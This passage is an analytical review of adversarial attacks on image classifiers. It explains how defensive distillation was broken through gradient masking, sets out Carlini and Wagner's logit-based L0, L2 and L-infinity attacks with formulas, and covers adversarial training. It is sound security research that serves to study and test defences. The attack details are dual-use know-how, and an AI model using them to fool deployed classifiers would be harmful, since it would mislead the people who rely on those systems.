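The same thing can happen without distillation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a constant leaves every decision unchanged but can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish. They attacked a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence that does not use distillation, with 100 small gradient steps and an L-infinity epsilon of 0.031. The attack had little success because the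 gradient was zero for almost every feature. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradient and gave a much lower, more accurate figure for robust accuracy.

### What the gradient measurements recorded

Papernot and colleagues attributed the defence's success mainly to a sharp reduction in the gradients. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the average size of the derivatives that an attacker would use. Without distillation, this average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images. With distillation at a temperature of 100, it exceeded 0.001 for only 172 images and was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908. They describe this as a reduction by factors of more than $10^{30}$ and infer that the network had become smoother around those images.

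These calculations used 32-bit arithmetic, in which numbers lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and soon become zero. Most of the 7,908 averages were therefore probably exact zeros. In the linear example, multiplying the weights by 100 reduces the gradient by a factor of more than $10^{200}$ without moving the boundary, so a reduction by a factor of $10^{30}$ is not evidence of robustness. A logit gap of about 92 is enough to produce a gradient of $10^{-40}$. Eight images gave averages that low even on the undistilled network.

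Derivatives at the test images were also the wrong thing to measure by the group's own standard. A derivative describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input, and one of the group's four requirements was that a defence also protect against larger changes.

Larger logits also explain why confidence on CIFAR-10 rose with the training temperature, since they give probabilities nearer to zero and one at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues wrote that, by increasing confidence, distillation "should lead to strictly better models".

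### Where exact scaling breaks down

Distillation does not simply multiply a deep network's logits by $T$. The measured ratio was 83 rather than 100, with a wide spread. Accuracy on MNIST also changed slightly, so the distilled and undistilled networks cannot have had identical decision boundaries. The logits may have grown less than expected partly because, as Hinton and colleagues showed, gradients from soft labels shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ at high temperatures. A student trained for a fixed number of epochs at an unchanged learning rate may therefore stop well before its logits reach their full size.

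If the teacher's logits had grown by the full factor of $T$, its labels at temperature $T$ would also have been no softer than those of an ordinary network at temperature 1, defeating the purpose of soft labels. Papernot and colleagues report an average top probability of only 0.14 on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 20, but they don't make clear whether they trained the network at that temperature or only evaluated it there. If they trained it at 20, its logits had grown far less than twentyfold.

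Uniform scaling of the logits also does not explain why the original JSMA fails on distilled networks. The attack uses the derivatives of the logits, not of the softmax output, so softmax saturation should not affect it. Carlini and Wagner explain that it treats changes to all logits as equally important. It will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if that pixel also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, although the second change has almost no effect on the output. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw, but multiplying every logit by 100 would also multiply both of the sums that JSMA uses to rank pixels by 100, so the attack would choose the same pixels. Distillation presumably changed the logits relative to each other as well.

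FGSM is the other exception, because it still fails when the distilled network's logits are divided by $T$ before the softmax. If the distilled network were an exactly scaled copy of an ordinary one, this division would recover the ordinary network, and FGSM would work. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain the failure.

So distilled networks differ from ordinary ones in more than scale, but the best evidence is that this difference doesn't make them more robust. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and used a stronger L2 attack to estimate the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05.

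### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides or destroys the gradients an attacker uses but leaves the network's wrong predictions in place. OpenAI's 2017 post explains it with a thought experiment. An image classifier normally outputs probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the image changes the probabilities slightly, and the gradient shows which changes make "cat" more likely. If the same model outputs only its top class, a tiny change to an image of an airplane leaves the output at "airplane". The gradient is then zero everywhere except at the boundary between classes, so the attacker no longer knows how to change the image.

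The model still classifies every image as it did before, so all of its adversarial examples remain. The attacker can no longer use the model's gradient to find them, but can use the gradient of a substitute model instead, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

A distilled network run at a temperature of 1 is almost equivalent to a model that outputs only the name of the top class. With ten classes, its output for most inputs rounds to a one and nine zeros in 32-bit arithmetic. The network is still differentiable in theory, but the computed derivatives for these inputs are zero.

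The post reports that defensive distillation masks gradients by accident, and that adversarial training does so to some extent too. It suggests that learning algorithms easily arrive at masking when the training objective requires resistance to attack and specifies nothing further. In *SoK*, Papernot and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use transferability to evade any defence that interferes with the search for adversarial examples but leaves the underlying errors in place. By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that their own method had this flaw, writing that it destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need "instead of reducing the model's error".

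### The control with fixed soft labels

One experiment in the 2015 paper seems to support the original explanation. To test whether any soft labels would work or the teacher's probabilities were essential, Papernot and colleagues trained the MNIST network on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the nine others (0.99 in total). JSMA succeeded against this network 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the distilled one. They attributed the difference to the teacher's probabilities, which contain information about similarities between classes that the fixed labels lack.

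Gradient masking explains the result at least as well. Fixed labels of 0.9 and 0.01 have a ratio of 90. At a temperature of 1, which the paper presumably used for this run but does not state, the network matches that ratio with a logit gap of $\ln 90$, or 4.5, and a larger gap increases the loss. The fixed labels therefore keep the logits small, so the softmax does not saturate and JSMA has a gradient to follow. Distillation at a high temperature makes the logits large, and the gradient vanishes.

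The two networks differed in both their labels and their training temperature, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. Distillation at a temperature of 1 comes closer to separating them, because it keeps the teacher's information and removes the high temperature. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded against that network 91.00% of the time, slightly more often than against the network trained on fixed labels. This might be because a teacher at a temperature of 1 gives nearly hard labels on MNIST, but distillation at 1 also gave no protection on CIFAR-10, where the teacher's probabilities were much less extreme. A better control would have been to train a network on hard labels or on the fixed soft labels at a temperature of 100, and then return the temperature to 1. If such a network had resisted JSMA as well as the distilled one did, the similarities between classes could not have been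 the cause.

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow independently tested fixed soft labels, a technique now known as label smoothing, and found that it gave partial resistance to FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggest that label smoothing may be sufficient against attacks that need little computation but not against stronger iterative ones. Single-step attacks such as FGSM use only the gradient at the original image, so they are the easiest to defeat with a misleading gradient. Partial resistance to FGSM is therefore weak evidence of where the adversarial examples are.

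### Blind spots or linearity

Szegedy and colleagues described networks as having "blind spots", and adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets of the input space that random sampling rarely finds. If these pockets form because a highly nonlinear network fits its training data too closely, soft labels might remove them by discouraging such a close fit. Carlini and Wagner describe this as the key idea behind defensive distillation.

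The evidence that overfitting causes adversarial examples was weak from the start. Szegedy and colleagues had found that some adversarial examples fool a second network trained on entirely different images, and concluded that they are not just the result of overfitting to one model or training set. Papernot and colleagues did not compare distillation with standard remedies for overfitting, on the grounds that adversarial examples are "not a traditional overfitting problem". Yet much of their argument for distillation is that soft labels keep the network from fitting the data too tightly.

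Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite cause, that networks are too linear. Their best evidence is that classifiers with no hidden layers are vulnerable too, even though they have no nonlinear structure to overfit with. A logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of them when attacked using FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25. Under the same attack, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of images across all ten digits. Carlini and Wagner say the linear explanation appears to be correct and makes the failure of distillation less surprising.

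The linear explanation accounts for only part of a deep network's behaviour. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can give a constant output around each training point and different outputs elsewhere. Defensive distillation produced roughly this kind of function, but the edges of the regions of constant output were about as close to the data as before.

In a linear classifier, training moves the decision boundaries further from the inputs only if it increases the logit gap by a larger factor than it increases the weights, and the distillation loss does not reward this.

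## The attacks that broke defensive distillation, and the authors' revision

Carlini and Wagner published their first attack on defensive distillation in July 2016, two months after Papernot and colleagues presented the method. A second paper, with much stronger attacks, followed in August. In both papers, they examined why existing attacks failed on distilled networks and found reasons that had little to do with robustness.

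### Why the older attacks failed

The attack that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 is known as L-BFGS, after its optimisation algorithm. Carlini and Wagner found that on a distilled network the gradient of the attack's loss is almost always zero because the softmax is saturated, so the algorithm makes no progress and stops. DeepFool is an L2 attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary and repeats. It fails for the same reason. The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues ran against distilled networks takes derivatives of the probabilities, and it fails for this reason too.

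L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by $T$ before the softmax or replaces the cross-entropy with an objective computed from the logits. Neither change alters the network, so the adversarial examples already existed before the attack was modified.

The original JSMA works from the logits, and fails because of its rule for choosing pixels. For each pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ and a target class $t$, it computes

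$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the sum described earlier for the target's logit, and $\beta$ is the sum for all the other logits together. Among the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, the attack picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$.

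The rule is flawed because $\beta$ gives every class other than the target the same weight. Suppose the network classifies a digit as a 7, the target is a 1, and a 0 is extremely unlikely. Brightening one pair of pixels raises the logit of 1 at a rate of 10, lowers that of 7 at a rate of 8, and raises that of 0 at a rate of 15. Then $\beta$ is +7 and the rule rejects the pair, even though it closes the gap between 7 and 1 at a rate of 18. Carlini and Wagner find it surprising that the rule works even on ordinary networks.

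Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still fails after the attacker divides the logits by $T$. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's July 2016 report for this failure, but the report does not mention rescaling the logits, so the evidence for the failure may be weaker than it seems.

Katzir and Elovici later explained part of FGSM's failure by separating targeted from untargeted attacks. The derivative of the cross-entropy for a class $k$ with respect to the logit $z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ if $i = k$, and $p_i$ otherwise, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. In a saturated network, the top class has a probability of 1 and every other class has 0. Ordinary FGSM uses the loss for the correct class, so all of these derivatives are zero. A targeted attack uses the loss for a wrong class, so the derivative is −1 for the target's logit and +1 for the top class's logit, the largest magnitudes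 possible. Katzir and Elovici report that the targeted version of FGSM breaks defensive distillation, and conclude that doing so never required a sophisticated attack.

Their explanation accounts for FGSM's failure on the unmodified network, but not for its reported failure after rescaling. It also conflicts with the August paper, in which L-BFGS and a targeted FGSM both fail. The discrepancy may come from how each group's code computed the loss. If a program computes the target's probability first and rounds it to zero before taking the logarithm, it loses the gradient. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.

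### The repaired JSMA

The July paper made JSMA work again with a few small changes. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ and took derivatives of the resulting probabilities, $\hat{F} = \text{softmax}(z/T)$, so that very unlikely classes hardly count. They also ranked pixels by $\alpha - \beta$ instead of $-\alpha\beta$, and considered one pixel at a time instead of pairs, which made each step several hundred times cheaper. The attack then selects the pixel

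$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j} \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero and the second term disappears. The rule then simplifies to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

On an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues had measured a 0.45% success rate at that temperature, with the same 112-pixel limit. The repaired attack also worked at all other temperatures from 1 to 100.

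Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. That would make the distilled network easier to attack, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they tuned the attack for distilled networks. It is probably better to compare each network's result under the attack that suits it. The original JSMA succeeded 95.89% of the time against Papernot and colleagues' undistilled network, almost the same as the modified attack's 96.4% against the distilled one.

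The attacker does not need to know the temperature. Anyone with the network's parameters can see that its logits are unusually large, and dividing them by any number that brings them back to an ordinary size should work.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that it is not enough to show that a defence stops existing attacks. When an attack fails, the designer should find out why and look for an argument that nobody can adapt the attack to succeed. JSMA had failed for superficial reasons, and it was never presented as finding the smallest possible change.

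### Attacks on the logits

The August paper replaced such heuristics with a general optimisation method. An ideal targeted attack would find the smallest change $\delta$ for which the network assigns $x + \delta$ to class $t$ and every feature stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the class directly, because a prediction either is $t$ or isn't, with nothing in between to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the network predicts $t$, and minimised

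$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target class matters compared with staying close to the original. The search never reaches the target class if $c$ is too small, and puts too little weight on distance if $c$ is too large. The attack therefore looks for the smallest $c$ that works.

They tried seven versions of $f$ on an ordinary, undistilled MNIST network. Two of these versions differ only in whether they use probabilities or logits:

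$$\left(\max_{i \neq t} F_i(x') - F_t(x')\right)^+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x')\right)^+$$

The $+$ means that negative values count as zero. With random targets, the version that used probabilities found an adversarial example between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels within their range, while the version that used logits succeeded every time.

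The difference comes from the shape of the softmax. On a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the decision boundary. For one objective based on the softmax output, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the boundary.

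Distillation makes the flat part of the curve much flatter, but the logit margin is computed without the softmax. Its gradient is the gradient of the largest non-target logit minus that of the target logit. If training multiplied every logit by 100, this gradient would become 100 times larger instead of vanishing, and dividing $c$ by 100 would give exactly the original optimisation problem. In the earlier linear example, an attacker who follows the gap between the logits reaches the boundary at the same epsilon with either set of weights.

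The same argument applies outside image classification. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a logit loss against image-captioning networks. The derivative of that loss with respect to the target word's logit stays at −1 until that logit is the largest, no matter how saturated the softmax is.

The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which makes the result independent of scale. However, a classifier with two classes has no third logit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that undefended ballot classifiers had zero gradients, and describes an attack that overcame this by dropping the denominator, which leaves essentially Carlini and Wagner's margin.

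The complete L2 attack minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The search changes $w$ instead of the pixels. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ is normally zero, so the attack stops trying to increase the target class's lead once its logit is the highest. A higher $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by $\kappa$. To avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, the attack starts from several random points near the image. It also rounds its result to the 256 brightness levels of a real image file, and the result counts as a success only if the rounded image still fools the network.

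Carlini and Wagner built attacks for the other two norms from the same parts. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel that contributed least, fixes it at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The L-infinity attack penalises only changes larger than a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever every change is below it. These attacks were often 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

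### How much distance distillation added

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the 2015 paper and distilled them at a temperature of 100. The earlier attacks all failed on the distilled networks. The three new attacks succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the average distortion for random target classes:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
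|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This is fair on MNIST, where the distances grew by 13% to 25%. But on CIFAR-10, the L2 distance grew by 82% and the L-infinity distance by 77%. The L2 distance also roughly doubled for the easiest targets, from 0.17 to 0.36, and rose from 0.51 to 0.92 for the hardest. Their more detailed comment, that the L2 attack did slightly worse and the L-infinity attack about equally well, does not fit these figures.

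The phrase is still accurate about security. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each one by about 0.011, or less than three of the 256 brightness levels. Without distillation, the shift is about one and a half levels. A person wouldn't notice either change, so having to make the larger one doesn't hinder an attacker.

The cause of the extra distance on CIFAR-10 is unclear. The CIFAR-10 network overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training data and 80% on other images, and soft labels may have reduced this overfitting. The distances are also upper bounds, so they would grow if the attack worked slightly less well on distilled networks. The paper reports no repeated training runs, which would help to rule out chance.

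On MNIST, at least, the higher temperature did not cause the increase in distance, since the correlation between the two was −0.05. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the JSMA test, the attack's success rate still fell steeply as the temperature rose. They did not report the same experiment for CIFAR-10, where it would have been more interesting.

### Transfer from an undefended network

In the August paper, Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples against an ordinary network and tested whether these also fooled the distilled one. They expected examples that barely cross the decision boundary to transfer poorly, since another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. So they raised $\kappa$ to produce examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence.

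They began with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The transfer rate rose steadily with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at $\kappa = 20$, where the first network assigns the target class a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than any other. They then trained the second network with defensive distillation at a temperature of 100. The transfer rate still reached 100%, but only at $\kappa = 40$.

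Distillation therefore made transfer harder without preventing it. Carlini and Wagner do not report how much distortion a confidence of 40 required, but high-confidence examples need larger changes. Their *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) gives a rough indication from undefended MNIST networks, where examples that transferred 98% of the time had an average L2 distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. Changes of that size are visible on MNIST, so the transfer test on the distilled network is better evidence that the wrong predictions remain than that an attacker could exploit them unnoticed.

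Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it both by attacking it directly with a strong method and by checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fool the defended one.

### The 2017 revision

In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted both criticisms and proposed a new version in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. The new version still trains two networks in sequence, but keeps both at a temperature of 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the oversized logits. The first network now supplies an uncertainty estimate for each training image instead of class probabilities.

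The estimate comes from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting. Papernot and McDaniel left it on after training and ran every training image through the first network 20 times, with different units missing each time. The uncertainty is the variance of the logits over the $N$ passes:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j}\left(z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x)\right)^2$$

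Here $z_j^m$ is the logit of class $j$ on pass $m$, and $\bar{z}_j$ is its average over the passes. If the logits change a lot depending on which units are missing, the network's prediction for the image is uncertain.

The second network has one more class than the task requires, an outlier class for inputs it should not trust. Its label for a training image with correct class $l$ is

$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{if } j = l \\ \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{if } j \text{ is the outlier class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

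where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty in the training set and $\alpha$, here 0.9, sets how much the uncertainty counts. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. Above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, so the second network learns to reject the image.

These labels do not indicate which digits resemble each other. A badly written 7 now gets a label that is partly "outlier" instead of partly 1. The revision drops both the high temperature and the information about similar classes, the two things Papernot and colleagues had originally credited for the method's success.

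Papernot and McDaniel expected the outlier class to help against larger perturbations. To deal with smaller ones, they added a term to the training loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes. The printed formula seems to contain sign errors, because it is constant for any correctly classified image and rewards large mistakes. They presumably meant to reward a wide gap in favour of the correct class, up to a limit of 40.

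They tested the method on MNIST with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which they call AdaDelta. The defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly and rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. The same architecture without the defence classified 98.41% correctly. The three attacks succeeded against the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. The defended network rejected or correctly classified a large share of the FGSM and JSMA examples with an L2 distortion below 4. Above a distortion of about 5, the perturbations began to change what the digit looked like to a person.

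The optimisation attack still had what Papernot and McDaniel call an "evasion window" at confidence values between 2 and 2.5. An attacker who can set the confidence would choose a value in that range.

Papernot and McDaniel improved on the 2015 evaluation by also testing adversarial examples made on other networks, both defended and undefended, with the same architecture and training data. These fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did. If the defence had mainly masked gradients, the transferred examples should have fooled it much more often. But the researchers used three existing attacks rather than designing one for this defence, and they describe their evaluation as preliminary.

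### Tests of the revision's ingredients

No independent test of the complete revision seems to have been published. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) bases its account of the method on Papernot and McDaniel's own paper. The closest evidence is Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detection methods, in which they attacked ten defences, two of them built on the same ideas as the revision.

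Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, a group that included Papernot and McDaniel, also used an outlier class in a defence. Unlike the revision, their defence trained the outlier class on adversarial examples. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had made against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the defended network directly, treating the outlier class as one more class to avoid. This attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

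The other defence was dropout uncertainty, in which Reuben Feinman and colleagues left dropout on while the network was in use and rejected inputs on which its predictions varied too much. This was harder to break. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the uncertainty measure into a single function and attacked that, but the defence still detected 60% of their examples. They traced the attack's failure to the uncertainty measure, which used probabilities instead of logits, so no value of $c$ suited the whole search. They then sampled several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units missing, and added up their logit losses. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

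Attacking the dropout defence required an average L2 distortion of 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10, the distortion grew fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner consider this the only one of the ten defences that they did not break completely. The result is weaker evidence about the revision, because the revision uses dropout only to produce the training labels. An attacker on the revision faces a single fixed network with an outlier class, which is closer to the defence that added 10% to the distortion. An adaptive attack would therefore probably break the revision, but nobody appears to have tried one.

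If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their failed first attempt, they would have credited the defence with catching most attacks by attackers with full knowledge of it. An adaptive attack can fail because of a badly chosen loss function, just as the older attacks failed on distilled networks, so its failure doesn't prove that a defence works. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a defence with a strong iterative attack and a loss function designed for that defence, rather than relying on FGSM or JSMA alone.

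They also recommend testing on more than MNIST. Apart from dropout, the defence that held up best on MNIST compared an input's internal features with those of the training data, but it was useless on CIFAR-10. The revision has results only for MNIST.

### Later variants

Mandal and Guo (2023), in *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, returned to the original high-temperature method and added a third network, the assistant, between the teacher and the student. The teacher's soft labels train the assistant, whose soft labels train the student. All three networks have the same architecture and temperature. Mandal and Guo used the nine-layer networks from 2015 and ran Carlini and Wagner's three attacks on all 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

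Mandal and Guo report that the student was generally more robust than the assistant, and that robustness tended to rise with temperature. The second finding contradicts the August 2016 paper, which found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and robustness. Mandal and Guo show the distances only in plots, and they cut the L0 and L-infinity attacks to 1,000 iterations, so some of the gain may come from weaker attacks. They also trained six networks in sequence after the teacher, and describe the improvement as noticeable but not huge.

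They did not design an attack for their variant, but this matters less than usual because Carlini and Wagner built their attacks for distilled networks and an assistant does not hide the logits. They also did not test whether attacks transfer from an undefended network. They conclude that distillation mostly "cannot provide substantial defense" against modern attacks.

*Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm* (Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro, 2023) uses the dropout uncertainty of the 2017 revision for a different purpose, to protect the teacher against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training set. The training images pass through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove perturbations from its input. The method then discards any image that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct well, and distils at a temperature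 of 5.

On German traffic signs, the student classified 76.09% of adversarial test images correctly, and Badjie and colleagues call the design "incredibly robust" to the attacks they used. The attacks were FGSM and an iterative version of it, both with an epsilon of 0.01 (between two and three brightness levels per pixel). They did not try an adaptive or logit-based attack, although Carlini and Wagner had shown seven years earlier that FGSM can fail on a distilled network even when the network is easy to fool. They also give no result for an undefended network under the same attacks, so readers cannot tell how much of the 76.09% is due to the defence.

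## How adversarial training works, and how far it holds today

Adversarial training measures the loss on attacked inputs, so a network can lower the loss only by classifying those inputs correctly or by making the attack fail. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a cat picture that is perturbed until the network labels it a vulture. The network is then trained to label the perturbed picture a cat. Szegedy and colleagues had this idea in 2013, but their attack was too slow to run throughout training. Since then, much of the progress has come from changing the attack.

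### The objective and the algorithm

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over inputs $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those of L-infinity size at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the worst loss the attacker can cause on one input, and the defender chooses the parameters that minimise its average. If this worst loss were close to zero for every input, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ could fool the network, however the attacker searched for it.

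Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Attack the network in its current state, looking for a perturbation within $\epsilon$ of each input that raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs, keeping the correct labels.
4. Update the parameters to lower that loss.
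5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at an exact maximum can be used to lower the whole objective. Neither condition holds, because common network components are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily during their training runs.

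A weak attack is a more serious problem because it underestimates the inner maximum, so the training loss can be low while damaging perturbations remain. Evaluations of defences have the same problem, but training can also lower the loss by changing the network in ways that make the attack weaker.

### The linear example again

For a linear classifier, FGSM solves the inner maximum exactly. It lowers the logit gap by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, adversarial training of a logistic regression therefore minimises the average of

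$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\right)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this in 2014. (Their printed formula also multiplies the $\epsilon$ term by $y$, which gives it the wrong sign for one of the two classes.)

The earlier two-class example had weights of $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and an input of $(2, -0.5, 1)$, which belongs to class A. Compare those weights with $(2.2, 0, 0)$ when the attacker has an $\epsilon$ of 1.5:

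| | Weights (2, −1, 0.5) | Weights (2.2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap on the unaltered input | 5 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Logit gap after the worst perturbation | −0.25 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| L-infinity distance to the boundary | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Ordinary training produces the weights in the left column because they give a wider gap. Adversarial training produces those on the right, which move the boundary from 1.43 to 2.00, beyond the 1.5 by which the attacker can shift each feature. A shift of that size can push the second feature from −0.5 to 1 and the third from 1 to −0.5, so both become evidence for the wrong class. The first feature falls only from 2 to 0.5 and is still evidence for A. Adversarial training therefore removes weight from the second and third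 features, which the attacker can reverse, and keeps it on the first.

Multiplying the weights by 100 turns the attacked gap of −0.25 into −25 and raises the adversarial loss from 0.83 to 25. Scaling lowers the loss only on inputs that the attack can't push across the decision boundary, as in the right-hand column. An adversarially trained classifier can therefore also end up with large logits and small gradients on such inputs.

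The example also shows that adversarial training can lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because it discards features that are useful when nobody is attacking. Suppose another input from class A is $(-0.2, -1, 1)$. The original weights give it a gap of 1.1 and classify it correctly, while the robust weights give it a gap of −0.44 and misclassify it.

The $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ term resembles L1 weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it is inside the logarithm, so its effect shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, while the effect of weight decay persists. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training data, whereas adversarial training with an epsilon of 0.25 worked well.

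### Training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical by using the much faster FGSM. They weighted the losses on the original and attacked inputs equally. On MNIST, this training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

Training on random noise was not an effective substitute for adversarial training. A network trained on images in which each pixel was randomly raised or lowered by 0.25 still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. The effects of random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce difficult training examples.

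These results measured robustness to the same attack that the network had trained on. Goodfellow and Papernot later acknowledged that iterative attacks usually fool a network trained this way. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). FGSM approximates the loss as linear, using the gradient at the original input. A network can achieve a low loss on the resulting examples either by being robust to every perturbation within $\epsilon$, or by having a loss surface that curves so sharply near each input that the gradient there is a poor guide for the attack. Both solutions satisfy the training objective.

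They tested an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. These attacks resemble FGSM but target the class the network considers least likely. The table shows error rates at an L-infinity epsilon of 16/256, compared with an error rate of 22.0% for both networks on unaltered images:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
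| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One-step examples transferred from an undefended network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |

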